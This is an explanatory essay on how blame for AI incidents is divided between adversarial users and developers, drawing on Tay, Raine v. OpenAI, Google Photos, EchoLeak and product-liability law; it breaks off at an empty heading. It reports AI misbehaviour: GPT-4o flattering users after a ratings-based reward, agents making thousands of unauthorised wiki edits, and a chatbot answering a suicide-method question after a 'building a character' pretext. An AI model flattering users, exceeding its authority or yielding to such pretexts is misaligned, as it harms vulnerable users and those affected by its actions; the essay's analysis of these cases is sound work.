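# Assigning Blame Between Adversarial Users and Developers After AI Incidents

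## What has to be explained after an AI incident, and who holds the records

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it. Definitions vary. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). After an incident, the company behind the system often says that users attacked or misused it, and critics answer that the design made the harm likely. Judging these claims requires evidence about what produced the behaviour, and the company usually has most of that evidence.

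Suppose a shop runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model that it rents from an AI company. A customer asks about a late refund, the chatbot calls him an idiot, and he posts a screenshot. The AI company is the developer because it trained the model and controls its weights (the learned numbers that determine its responses), its updates and its internal records. The shop is the deployer because it built a product on the model, though sometimes one company is both developer and deployer.

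### Possible causes

At least six things could have produced the insult, and several may have worked together.

- The customer provoked it. An adversarial user deliberately tries to make a system do what its makers meant it not to do, and a screenshot can leave out the messages in which he tried.
- The system prompt was faulty. These are standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model, usually out of the user's sight. Small edits can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic told the model behind its programming assistant Claude Code to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and the company removed the line after four days.
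- An update changed the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.
- Training gave the model the tendency. Its training text may have contained abuse, or the people rating its answers may have rewarded sarcasm. An update can also bring in a training fault: OpenAI's early assessment was that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to weaken the signal that kept GPT-4o's flattery in check.
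- Someone planted text where the chatbot would read it. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The person using Copilot did not have to do anything.
- The model was working as usual and produced a bad answer. In November 2024 Google's Gemini told a student who wanted help with homework "Please die." Google's statement, which appears in CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, was that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses".

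The last of these is easy to forget because most lists of causes come from computer security and cover attacks. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) keeps it as the null hypothesis, so that an investigator does not begin by assuming an attacker.

Something close to the invented case happened to the parcel firm DPD in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get its chatbot to connect him with a person. He asked it for a joke, then for a poem about its failings, then asked it to swear, and it obliged each time. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (2024) that DPD's explanation was that "an error occurred after a system update". The AI-generated summary in the OECD's public incident monitor, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism*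 (2024), attributes the swearing to the update, though DPD had said only that the error came after it. Beauchamp's screenshots show that he made the requests, but they cannot show whether the chatbot would have refused them two days earlier, which we would need to know to judge the update's role.

### Who acted, why, and who should answer for it

Public arguments about incidents tend to run three questions together: who or what performed the action, why it happened, and who should answer for it. Investigators call the answer to the first an actor attribution and the answer to the second a causal explanation. In the shop example, if the screenshot is genuine, everyone knows that the chatbot wrote the insult, but nobody yet knows why. Even if the shop then proves that the developer's update caused the insult, the customer can still say that the shop chose to put the chatbot in front of him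 and owes him the apology.

Researchers separated these questions early. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) distinguishes between what sequence of events led to a failure, whether malicious action was behind it, which party is responsible, and whether anyone could have prevented it. The subtitle of *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) contains two questions, "Did the Artificial Intelligence System Do It?" and "Why?"

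With AI agents, which take actions through tools over many steps with little human direction, it can be unclear even who acted. In September 2026 a group of volunteers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. They could read what the agents had posted, but for most of the newly found sites they could not tell which company, if any, was running the agents (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). In other cases the agent's owner is known, but what the owner wanted is disputed. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) treats distinguishing what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended" as the central forensic problem.

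Technical evidence alone cannot settle who should answer for an AI incident, because the answer depends partly on what duties each party had. Much depends on whether the incident involved foreseeable misuse, which is use that breaks the rules but that a careful designer should have expected and planned for. If baiting a shop's chatbot is foreseeable misuse, proof that a customer baited it does not clear the shop or the developer.

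### But-for causes

Lawyers looking for the cause of a harm first ask whether a factor was a but-for cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. The Ninth Circuit's *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined*, a jury instruction for American employment-discrimination cases, tells jurors to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure can be a but-for cause, and neither has to be the sole or main cause.

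Now suppose the customer had spent ten messages goading the chatbot, and the developer had shipped an update the day before that made the model more likely to insult users who provoke it. If the insult would not have happened without both the goading and the update, then both caused it in the same sense. Proving that the user provoked the chatbot therefore does not rule out a design fault, and the reverse is also true.

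The but-for test has two known weaknesses. First, if the goading and the update were each enough to cause the insult, removing either one would not have prevented it, so neither would count as a cause. The usual fix is to ask whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient. Second, the test counts too many things as causes. The late refund is also a but-for cause of the insult, but nobody would blame the AI's behaviour on it.

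People therefore select among causes, and they consider more than whether each cause was necessary. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants' ratings of how much the loss depended on the user and on the AI did not differ significantly. But on a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the user's blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen the hacking, the AI received more blame (73.7) than the user (49.7). These are reactions to a short fictional story in which every fact was certain, unlike in real disputes. Still, they suggest that two people can fully agree about what depended on what and still disagree about blame.

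### Who holds the records

To learn whether a model update mattered, investigators have to run the same conversation on the old and new versions with everything else unchanged. They have to do this many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. They need both model versions, the system prompt and any text the chatbot looked up, and no single party is sure to have all of these.

| Party | Records it usually holds | What it usually lacks | Usual access |
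|---|---|---|---|
| User | Transcript, screenshots, data export | System prompt, looked-up text, exact model version, safety flags | Black-box |
| Deployer | System prompt, stored conversations, looked-up documents, tool traces (records of the model's actions in other software), settings | Weights, training data, the developer's change history | Grey-box |
| Developer | Weights and earlier versions, training data, safety flags, change history | Some of the deployer's documents and settings; effects on outsiders | White-box |
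| Injured party | Its own server logs, and whatever the system left behind | The conversation, the instructions, often the operator's name | Black-box |

In incidents involving AI agents, the injured party is often not the user. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a volunteer-run programming site. Those affected had the edits, some with signatures such as "OpenAIResearcher", and public server logs suggesting that the traffic came from Microsoft Azure, cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses. They did not have the agents' instructions. People outside the developer also often notice incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents.

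How long a record lasts depends on who keeps it. A ChatGPT user can request an export of chat history and other account data, but OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* warns that an export cannot restore deleted chats and that users of business workspaces cannot make one themselves. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user of its consumer products deletes a chat, the company normally removes it from its storage within 30 days. If Anthropic's automated systems flagged the chat as breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, so the scores could remain for years after the text is deleted.

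The last column of the table follows Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who define access by the records an investigator can obtain. White-box access covers the model's internals and how the developer produced them: weights, saved earlier versions, training data and training settings. Grey-box access covers only the deployment: logs, prompts, retrieved documents, tool traces and configuration. Black-box access covers inputs, outputs and anything else visible from outside. Auditors already used these terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds a separate "outside-the-box" category for documents, code and internal test results, which a developer can share without giving access to the model.

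Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer links the behaviour to tampered training examples with high confidence. The firm can show that the suspicious document in its database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. The regulator has only the outputs, so it can show that the assistant behaved harmfully but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model read. The scenario only illustrates their scheme, and they say that nobody has yet tried the procedure on a body of real investigations.

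A party's role does not determine which records it can access. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own machines, and found that the user's disk held full conversations, the model's written reasoning and a history of its tool use. Normally a deployer has these records. Outsiders can also gain access if the developer agrees. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

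### What outsiders lack

A user may have the whole conversation and still not know what changed in the model that week. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it finished on Friday. A small group of users had received the update earlier, in a trial. Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The same sentence typed on Wednesday, Saturday and Monday morning could have gone to three different configurations. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update, and it later conceded that its release notes had included too little detail. Exporting the conversation would not have helped much. According to *ChatGPT Export Format*, a third party's technical description, each exported conversation carries a model label, but OpenAI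 had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

The user cannot see the exact model version and settings behind the answer, the list of recent changes, the system prompt, any text the model looked up, the safety systems' flags, or how many other people got the same answer. Some of this may no longer exist, because the full text the model received, including the system prompt and looked-up documents, usually disappears with the request unless someone logged it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model-version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model and settings that produced it. They also observe that the evidence that could best explain an incident is often the hardest for the people it first hurt to get.

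An incident can be hard to explain even for a developer that has the records. The faulty line in Claude Code's system prompt was one of three changes that Anthropic made in March and April 2026, each affecting different users on a different schedule. At first Anthropic struggled to tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the faults. It found the line by removing parts of the system prompt one at a time and measuring the effect, which is the but-for test applied to software. Users' reproducible examples helped, but only Anthropic had the full list of changes.

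### Where the positions part

People who argue about these incidents mostly take one of three positions. Some think adversarial users cause the failures, since the system would have behaved acceptably if nobody had tried to break it. Others think the design causes them, since anything released to the public is known to face hostile users. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look for a single culprit, and would rather ask which of many contributing conditions somebody could have changed.

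Part of the disagreement over blame is about duty, and a large part is about facts. The factual questions include whether the failure would have happened without an adversarial user, and how much an outsider can infer from a chatbot's outputs or from the traces that agents leave on other people's servers. Developers have reasons to blame users, so it matters how well their explanations have held up as more evidence came out. It also matters whether courts and disclosure laws can get the records from the companies that hold them.

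## The case that adversarial users caused the failure

People who blame adversarial users accept that the system produced the harmful output, but they say that whoever worked to make it misbehave should answer for the result. This view usually comes from developers, which is a reason to check their facts but not to dismiss the argument.

### The arguments

A developer can test only a tiny share of what people might type into a chatbot, and someone whose first attempt fails can reword it and try again. If each hostile attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so even a failure that reached only one user in a million would reach about 900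 people a week. Some failures will happen under any design, so a single failure is weak evidence of how careful the designer was.

Advocates add that evasion is the user's own act. Someone who gets past a refusal usually knows he is doing it, while the developer usually cannot see his intent. OpenAI made a version of this point when it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. Carro and Lagnado's participants seem to have shared some of this intuition, since they blamed the user who ordered a theft far more than the AI that carried it out.

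Terms of use make the intuition part of a contract. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations". *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company has invoked this rule in court. On this view, it is sensible for the developer to build safeguards that are good enough for ordinary use, and for the user, who alone knows what he intends, to promise not to attack them and to bear the consequences if he breaks that promise.

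If every successful attack counted as a design fault, a developer could protect itself only by refusing any request that an attacker might misuse. Novelists, nurses and grieving relatives all have reasons to ask a chatbot about suicide, and a chatbot that refused them all would be much less useful to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an October 2025 post that restrictions adopted for mental-health reasons had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". Edelson PC, which represents the plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI, uses the post against him in its *First Amended Complaint*.

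### Tay

Microsoft blamed hostile users for the failure of Tay, a chatbot it released on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with 40 million users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft meant Tay to learn about language from the people it chatted with. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

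Microsoft's first statement blamed a coordinated effort by some users to make Tay respond inappropriately, and said the company was "making some adjustments". On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, published a longer explanation and an apology. He still described a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", but wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse and had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said the company took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

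Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a common belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay posted the phrase they supplied and also learned it. If that is right, a user could choose what Tay posted immediately and also affect what it later told other people.

Microsoft's claim that the attack was coordinated carries some weight, since the company had the messages and account records. Fortune (2016) also reported that many of the pranksters came from 4chan and 8chan, two message boards with a reputation for such pranks. But people from the same message board can take part without a plan. A trick that works spreads quickly through screenshots, and many people copying it could look much like a coordinated campaign. Lee did not say how many people took part or how they had organised themselves.

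Coordination makes little difference to whether users were a cause, because they supplied the abuse either way. It matters more for judging the design. Microsoft's surprise is fairly easy to excuse if breaking Tay took an organised campaign, but harder if bored strangers kept finding the same trick within a day.

According to eWeek, Tay began by parroting people and ended up generating racially and politically charged posts of its own. Users wrote the posts that Tay repeated, and Microsoft supplied the account and the audience, but nobody chose the words in the posts that Tay generated. Hostile users may still have caused those posts by teaching Tay the material, but the cause may also have been something Tay learned before its launch. Finding out would require comparing copies of Tay from before and after the launch, which only Microsoft could have had.

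Tay insulted some people who had not attacked it. One was Zoe Quinn, a game developer, whom Tay abused after other users had steered it. Quinn blamed Microsoft for not asking during design how somebody could use the software to hurt people.

Lee's account explains the cause better than the first statement because he named both the attack and the oversight, and the posts may well have needed both. But he didn't give enough detail for anyone else to judge the oversight. If the flaw was a command that made Tay repeat whatever a stranger typed, a tester trying to embarrass the company might have found it in an afternoon, whereas a subtler flaw would reflect better on Microsoft's preparation. It is unclear whether XiaoIce's record supports Microsoft's defense. That record suggests that a chatbot of this general kind could talk to millions of people safely, but XiaoIce ran in another country for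 a different public, and Lee's readers had no way to tell whether the important difference was the users or the software.

### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has made the argument in a much graver case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to help him write a note. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that the family's lawyers promised to prove that OpenAI had rushed the model to market.

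OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and said a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suffered from suicidal thoughts "for several years before he ever used ChatGPT". The company also said he had broken its terms by getting around its safeguards, in part by disguising why he was asking.

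*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes OpenAI attributing the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Defence lawyers routinely plead every alternative they can, so this list shouldn't be read as OpenAI's considered theory of what happened. Unauthorized use breaks the company's rules, and unintended use is use the designers did not want. Only "unforeseeable" concerns what the designers should have expected, and it is the hardest to defend, because OpenAI warned in its own published guidance in February 2025 that a model might do harm by following instructions, and gave self-harm instructions as an example. The words "in part" also leave open the possibility that the design contributed to the harm.

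Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied in a statement carried by Carrier Management (2025) that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. His firm had explained this claim in the amended complaint it filed earlier that autumn.

Much of it concerns OpenAI's written rules for its models. From July 2022, the company's guidelines called for models to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o launched, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under its mental health guidance, the model should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section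 on taking extra care in risky situations.

These changes may matter less than the lawyers claim. Edelson PC describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text it quotes covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower. The 2025 version still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. Publishing new rules also does not by itself change how a model behaves. The lawyers point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, after the second change, but a worsening crisis could have produced the same rise. Unlike the family, OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o began to answer differently in February.

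The complaint's evidence about warnings seems stronger, if its figures are right. The lawyers say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The weekly count rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. None of the flags ended a conversation. The last photograph Adam uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The lawyers do not explain how they got these scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside programmers, so somebody could have run the saved chats through it afterwards. In that case, the scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI's staff or systems had noticed at the time.

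They also object to how GPT-4o worked in ordinary use. It kept a memory of earlier chats by default, had a humanlike manner, and tended to agree with whatever the user felt. Its safeguards were also less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged on the day the family first sued. GPT-4o scored 100% in OpenAI's published single-prompt tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in a later test with conversations of several turns. Non-adversarial users have long conversations too, so a fault of this kind would be hard to blame on misuse. But the family's lawyers call OpenAI's emphasis on long chats a distraction. They say that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and that the real fault was OpenAI's decision to abandon its refusal rule.

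### Two readings of one chat history

OpenAI and the family agree that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help. OpenAI treats the 100-plus referrals as evidence that the safeguards worked and that Adam ignored the referrals. The family's lawyers say ChatGPT would suggest help and then continue with the subject because of the Model Spec's rule against quitting. Both descriptions can be true. The number of referrals is hard to interpret without knowing what came next in each conversation, since a chatbot that gives a helpline number and then answers the dangerous question offers little protection.

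The best evidence that Adam evaded the safeguards comes from an exchange in March 2025. ChatGPT offered to help him if he was asking about a method "from a writing or world-building angle", and also offered support if his reasons were personal. When he asked something more specific, ChatGPT at first did not answer and gave him crisis resources. It answered after he said he was building a character.

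OpenAI can fairly say that he gave a false reason to get past a refusal, but the family can fairly reply that ChatGPT had just suggested that reason. He had also told ChatGPT earlier that month that he often fantasised about killing himself, and the system had a record of this. In many of the other exchanges in the complaint, he disguised nothing. On his last night, according to Edelson PC, he gave no cover story about a character, and ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking. If the excerpts are fair, evasion can explain some of the answers he received, but not all of them, and not some of the worst.

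Both sides also cite Adam's earlier suffering. The family's own lawyers quote him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the cause lay elsewhere, while the family treats it as one more warning that the system received. An existing illness does not exclude a second cause, and it can make a bad answer more dangerous. Whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT is much harder to answer than why ChatGPT responded as it did, because engineers could at least try rerunning the conversations, but no one can rerun the months before his death without the chatbot.

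In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint used selected parts of the chats that "require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so at that point the public could read only two sets of extracts. By 17 December 2025 the family had decided to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

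At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine be coordinated with other suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 suits in the group, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 and reported that the judge had paused them until a trial judge took over. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. OpenAI argues in that proceeding that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter standards of product liability law. The Raines also allege negligence, so a win for OpenAI on that point would not by itself end the dispute over ChatGPT's design.

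### What the arguments can prove

Evidence of evasion can show that a user was a but-for cause. If ChatGPT would have gone on refusing without the line about a character, that line helped to cause the answer. But the same evidence bears on the safeguard, because the effort an attack takes, whether weeks of skilled work or a few words, is a rough measure of how strong the safeguard was. Tay took three words, if the common account is right, and ChatGPT took one short sentence, which suggests that both were easy to break. A developer that uses evasion as a defence should therefore say how extensive it was, which Microsoft never did for Tay.

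No system can resist everyone, so a failure does not by itself show that a system was badly designed. But this does not clear the developer, who still has to show that the attack would have defeated any practical design, for instance by running the same messages against other designs available at the time and finding that those fail too. The argument is most convincing when failures are rare. A model that fails more than a quarter of its tests on self-harm instructions fails far more often than in the one-in-a-thousand leak imagined earlier, although how bad that is depends on how difficult the test conversations were.

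The drawbacks of a safer design depend on which design the critics want. A chatbot could keep talking to someone in distress while withholding information about methods, which is close to what the Model Spec asked for on paper. This would inconvenience some novelists, but companies could still offer a general-purpose chatbot. Yet both sides in Raine often write as though OpenAI had to choose between refusing to discuss suicide and staying in the conversation. The family's lawyers add that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to impose a firm rule when it wanted one. The comparison is imperfect, since a blunt refusal might hurt a suicidal teenager but would not hurt someone asking for the text of a book. The clinicians whom the lawyers cite, however, recommended that instead of staying silent, ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying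 that it is not human and pointing the user to people who can help.

A developer would need to prove more than misuse to show that its design was not a cause at all. It could show that its system never produced the output, because someone forged the screenshot or edited the reply, or that every reasonable alternative design would have produced much the same output from the same messages. The developer usually holds the records needed to show either, so it can often prove such a defence when it has a good one.

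The terms of use explain the least about what happened. They record what the user promised, which a court may consider when it divides responsibility, though a 16-year-old's promise generally binds him less than an adult's would. They do not bind people like Quinn, who are harmed by someone else's misuse and may never have agreed to anything. A clause that forbids users to bypass the safeguards is also some evidence that the company expected them to try, which matters if the legal question is whether the misuse was foreseeable.

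## The case that the design caused the failure

People who blame the design point out that companies expect attacks. The developer chooses the training data and safeguards, decides how much testing is enough, and sets the release date. It can't know which of its millions of users will be hostile, but it can be sure that some will be, just as a carmaker can be sure that some of its customers will crash. On this view, the product has to work even when some users are hostile, so identifying one of them after a failure does little to explain why it happened.

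The developer can also prevent harm more easily than users can. One change to the system protects everyone, including people like Zoe Quinn, whom Tay abused because of what other users had done and who could not have taken any precaution. Legal economists call the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider", and many of them would make that party pay, to give it a reason to prevent the next one. In AI failures, that party is probably the developer in most cases. But a shop that gives its chatbot the wrong refund policy can correct the mistake far more easily than the company that trained the model.

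Joanna Bryson made this argument about Tay in *Bot authoring is not tool building*. She was answering a fellow AI researcher, Alex Champandard, who had objected that nobody blames Photoshop for what people make with it. Bryson replied that Tay was something Microsoft had made, not a tool for making things. If Microsoft had sold a bot-building kit and 4% of customers had built abusive bots, she thought people might condemn those customers while still discussing whether to regulate the kit. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft had invited the public to talk to. She wrote that the company "certainly should have known better", though she praised it for taking responsibility.

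Her distinction is harder to apply to a model that other businesses rent. OpenAI created ChatGPT, as Microsoft created Tay, but a shop's chatbot is the work of both the shop and the company that trained the model. That company has sold the shop something closer to a kit than a finished chatbot.

### Google Photos

Users might have provoked the failures of Tay and ChatGPT, but nobody provoked the one in Google Photos. The app, which Google released in May 2015, sorted people's pictures into folders by what it recognised in them. That June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software engineer in Brooklyn, found a folder labelled "gorillas". *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that it held more than 80 photos he had taken of a friend, who is Black, at a concert. Other reports say that Alciné, who is also Black, was in the pictures with her.

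He posted a screenshot on Twitter. CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* reports that about two hours later Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, asked him for permission to examine the data in his account. Google held the model and the training data, but it still wanted the user's permission before it looked at the mislabeled photos. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the first fix did not work, and Google then stopped tagging any photo "gorilla". Zunger also promised longer-term work, including "better recognition of dark skinned faces".

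The fullest explanation of the error came from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They told The New York Times, for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), that the training images had included too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release. Both spoke anonymously, eight years after the error. But their account fits a Google spokesman's statement in the same article that the company had since improved its technology by "diversifying our image datasets".

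Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, is more cautious about the cause of such errors. He suggests that the training data may have been unbalanced, that the people who tagged the images may have used racist terms, or that engineers may not have made fairness a goal. He says outsiders cannot tell which without an independent audit. This uncertainty does not help Google much, because all three causes lie in how the system was built, so an investigator can be confident that the design was at fault without knowing which part of it was.

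Kayser-Bril also ran a small experiment on Google Vision, Google's image-labelling service. He gave it pictures of cartoon characters, then versions with only the skin darkened. In most cases, the label changed from human to animal. He does not say how many pictures he used, and cartoons are a poor substitute for photographs. Still, the experiment isolates skin colour as a but-for cause of the label, which Alciné's screenshot could not do.

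### Testing the repair from outside

In 2018 the magazine Wired ran more than 40,000 images of animals through Google Photos. According to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018), the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey".

An empty search result can mean that the software does not recognise gorillas, or that it recognises them and Google has blocked the word. Other evidence suggested a block. The app found baboons, gibbons and orangutans. A system that was bad at recognising apes and monkeys would probably have missed those too. Two other Google products, Google Assistant and Cloud Vision, could identify gorillas. Google confirmed to Wired that it had removed the terms because of the 2015 incident.

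In 2023, The New York Times repeated the test on four companies' apps, using only 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but not gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Wired's searches had found baboons and orangutans five years earlier, so Google had probably widened the block since then. Apple's app also failed on most primates, although a search for "gorilla" returned a photo of Gorilla Tape, which had the word printed on it. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals, so its failure on gorillas was not evidence of a specific block. A search for gorillas in Amazon's app returned a range of primates.

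Google again confirmed it had blocked the labels, and its spokesman said the benefit of having them "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple declined to comment. The evidence from outputs was much the same for both companies, but the claim that Apple deliberately blocked the labels remains an inference.

Neither test could show whether Google had repaired the original fault. An app that never applies the label "gorilla" cannot apply it to a person, however badly its model still confuses the two. The block protected users from the insult but removed the evidence outsiders needed to check the model. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, still thought the block was a reasonable trade, at least for a while, because few people need to search for gorillas. Her reasoning supports the argument about easy prevention, since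 Google could stop this particular harm for every user by giving up a few search terms, while users had no way to stop it themselves.

It is unclear whether the block is still in place in late 2026. The New York Times' 2023 test appears to be the last careful one on primates. Google Photos now offers a search tool called Ask Photos, which runs on Google's Gemini models, alongside the older search. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo, but users complain about its other searches too. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* states that the block survived for nearly a decade but describes no test. Google does seem to block other words. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user found in August 2026 that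 neither kind of search returned anything for "weed" or "cannabis", although "hemp" brought up the pictures.

### Foreseeable misuse in product liability

Alciné used the app as Google intended, so nobody had to ask whether he shared the blame. That question does arise when a user has broken the rules, and product liability law offers a developed way to approach it. American rules differ from state to state, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The *Restatement* treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. A product can also be defective because the maker failed to warn about a foreseeable risk.

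Foreseeable risks include those that come from misuse. Kitchen chairs are made for sitting, but everyone knows that people stand on them to change light bulbs, so a careful maker builds them strong enough to stand on. A "do not stand" label is usually not enough if a slightly stronger leg would have removed the danger. Similarly, a ban on misuse in the terms of use is a poor substitute for a safeguard that the developer could easily have built.

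Misuse can still defeat a claim entirely, but California's standard jury instructions require the maker to prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Telling a chatbot that a dangerous question is for a story, as Adam Raine did, would be hard to describe as unforeseeable.

Even foreseeable misuse may reduce what the user recovers, because under comparative fault a jury divides responsibility by percentage. Suppose a chatbot refuses to tell a man how to disable the safety cut-off on his gas heater. He then falsely claims to be a heating engineer, and it tells him. The heater starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage to his flat, and he sues the developer. The jury finds the design defective because a lie that simple was foreseeable. It assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to him, so he recovers $60,000.

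If the jury had reversed the percentages, he would recover $40,000 in California, which reduces an award by the claimant's share of the fault, however large. He would get nothing in many other states, which bar recovery by anyone who bears more than half the fault.

Suppose the fire also does $100,000 of damage to the flat next door. The neighbour did nothing wrong, so a court would not reduce her award. With the original 60–40 split, some states would have her collect $60,000 from the developer and $40,000 from the man, who may not have it. Others would let her collect everything from the developer, who could then seek the man's share from him. Proof of misuse therefore helps a developer much more when the person suing is the one who misused the system. In Raine, it could reduce an award without defeating the claim, if the case gets that far and the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

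The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea before anyone has suffered harm. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The Act's risk-management rules require providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to assess the risks of both such misuse and proper use. The reference to other systems is useful for agents, which may receive most of their input from software rather than people. A separate article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity also covers deliberate attacks on a system's vulnerabilities.

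### Counting design failures at work

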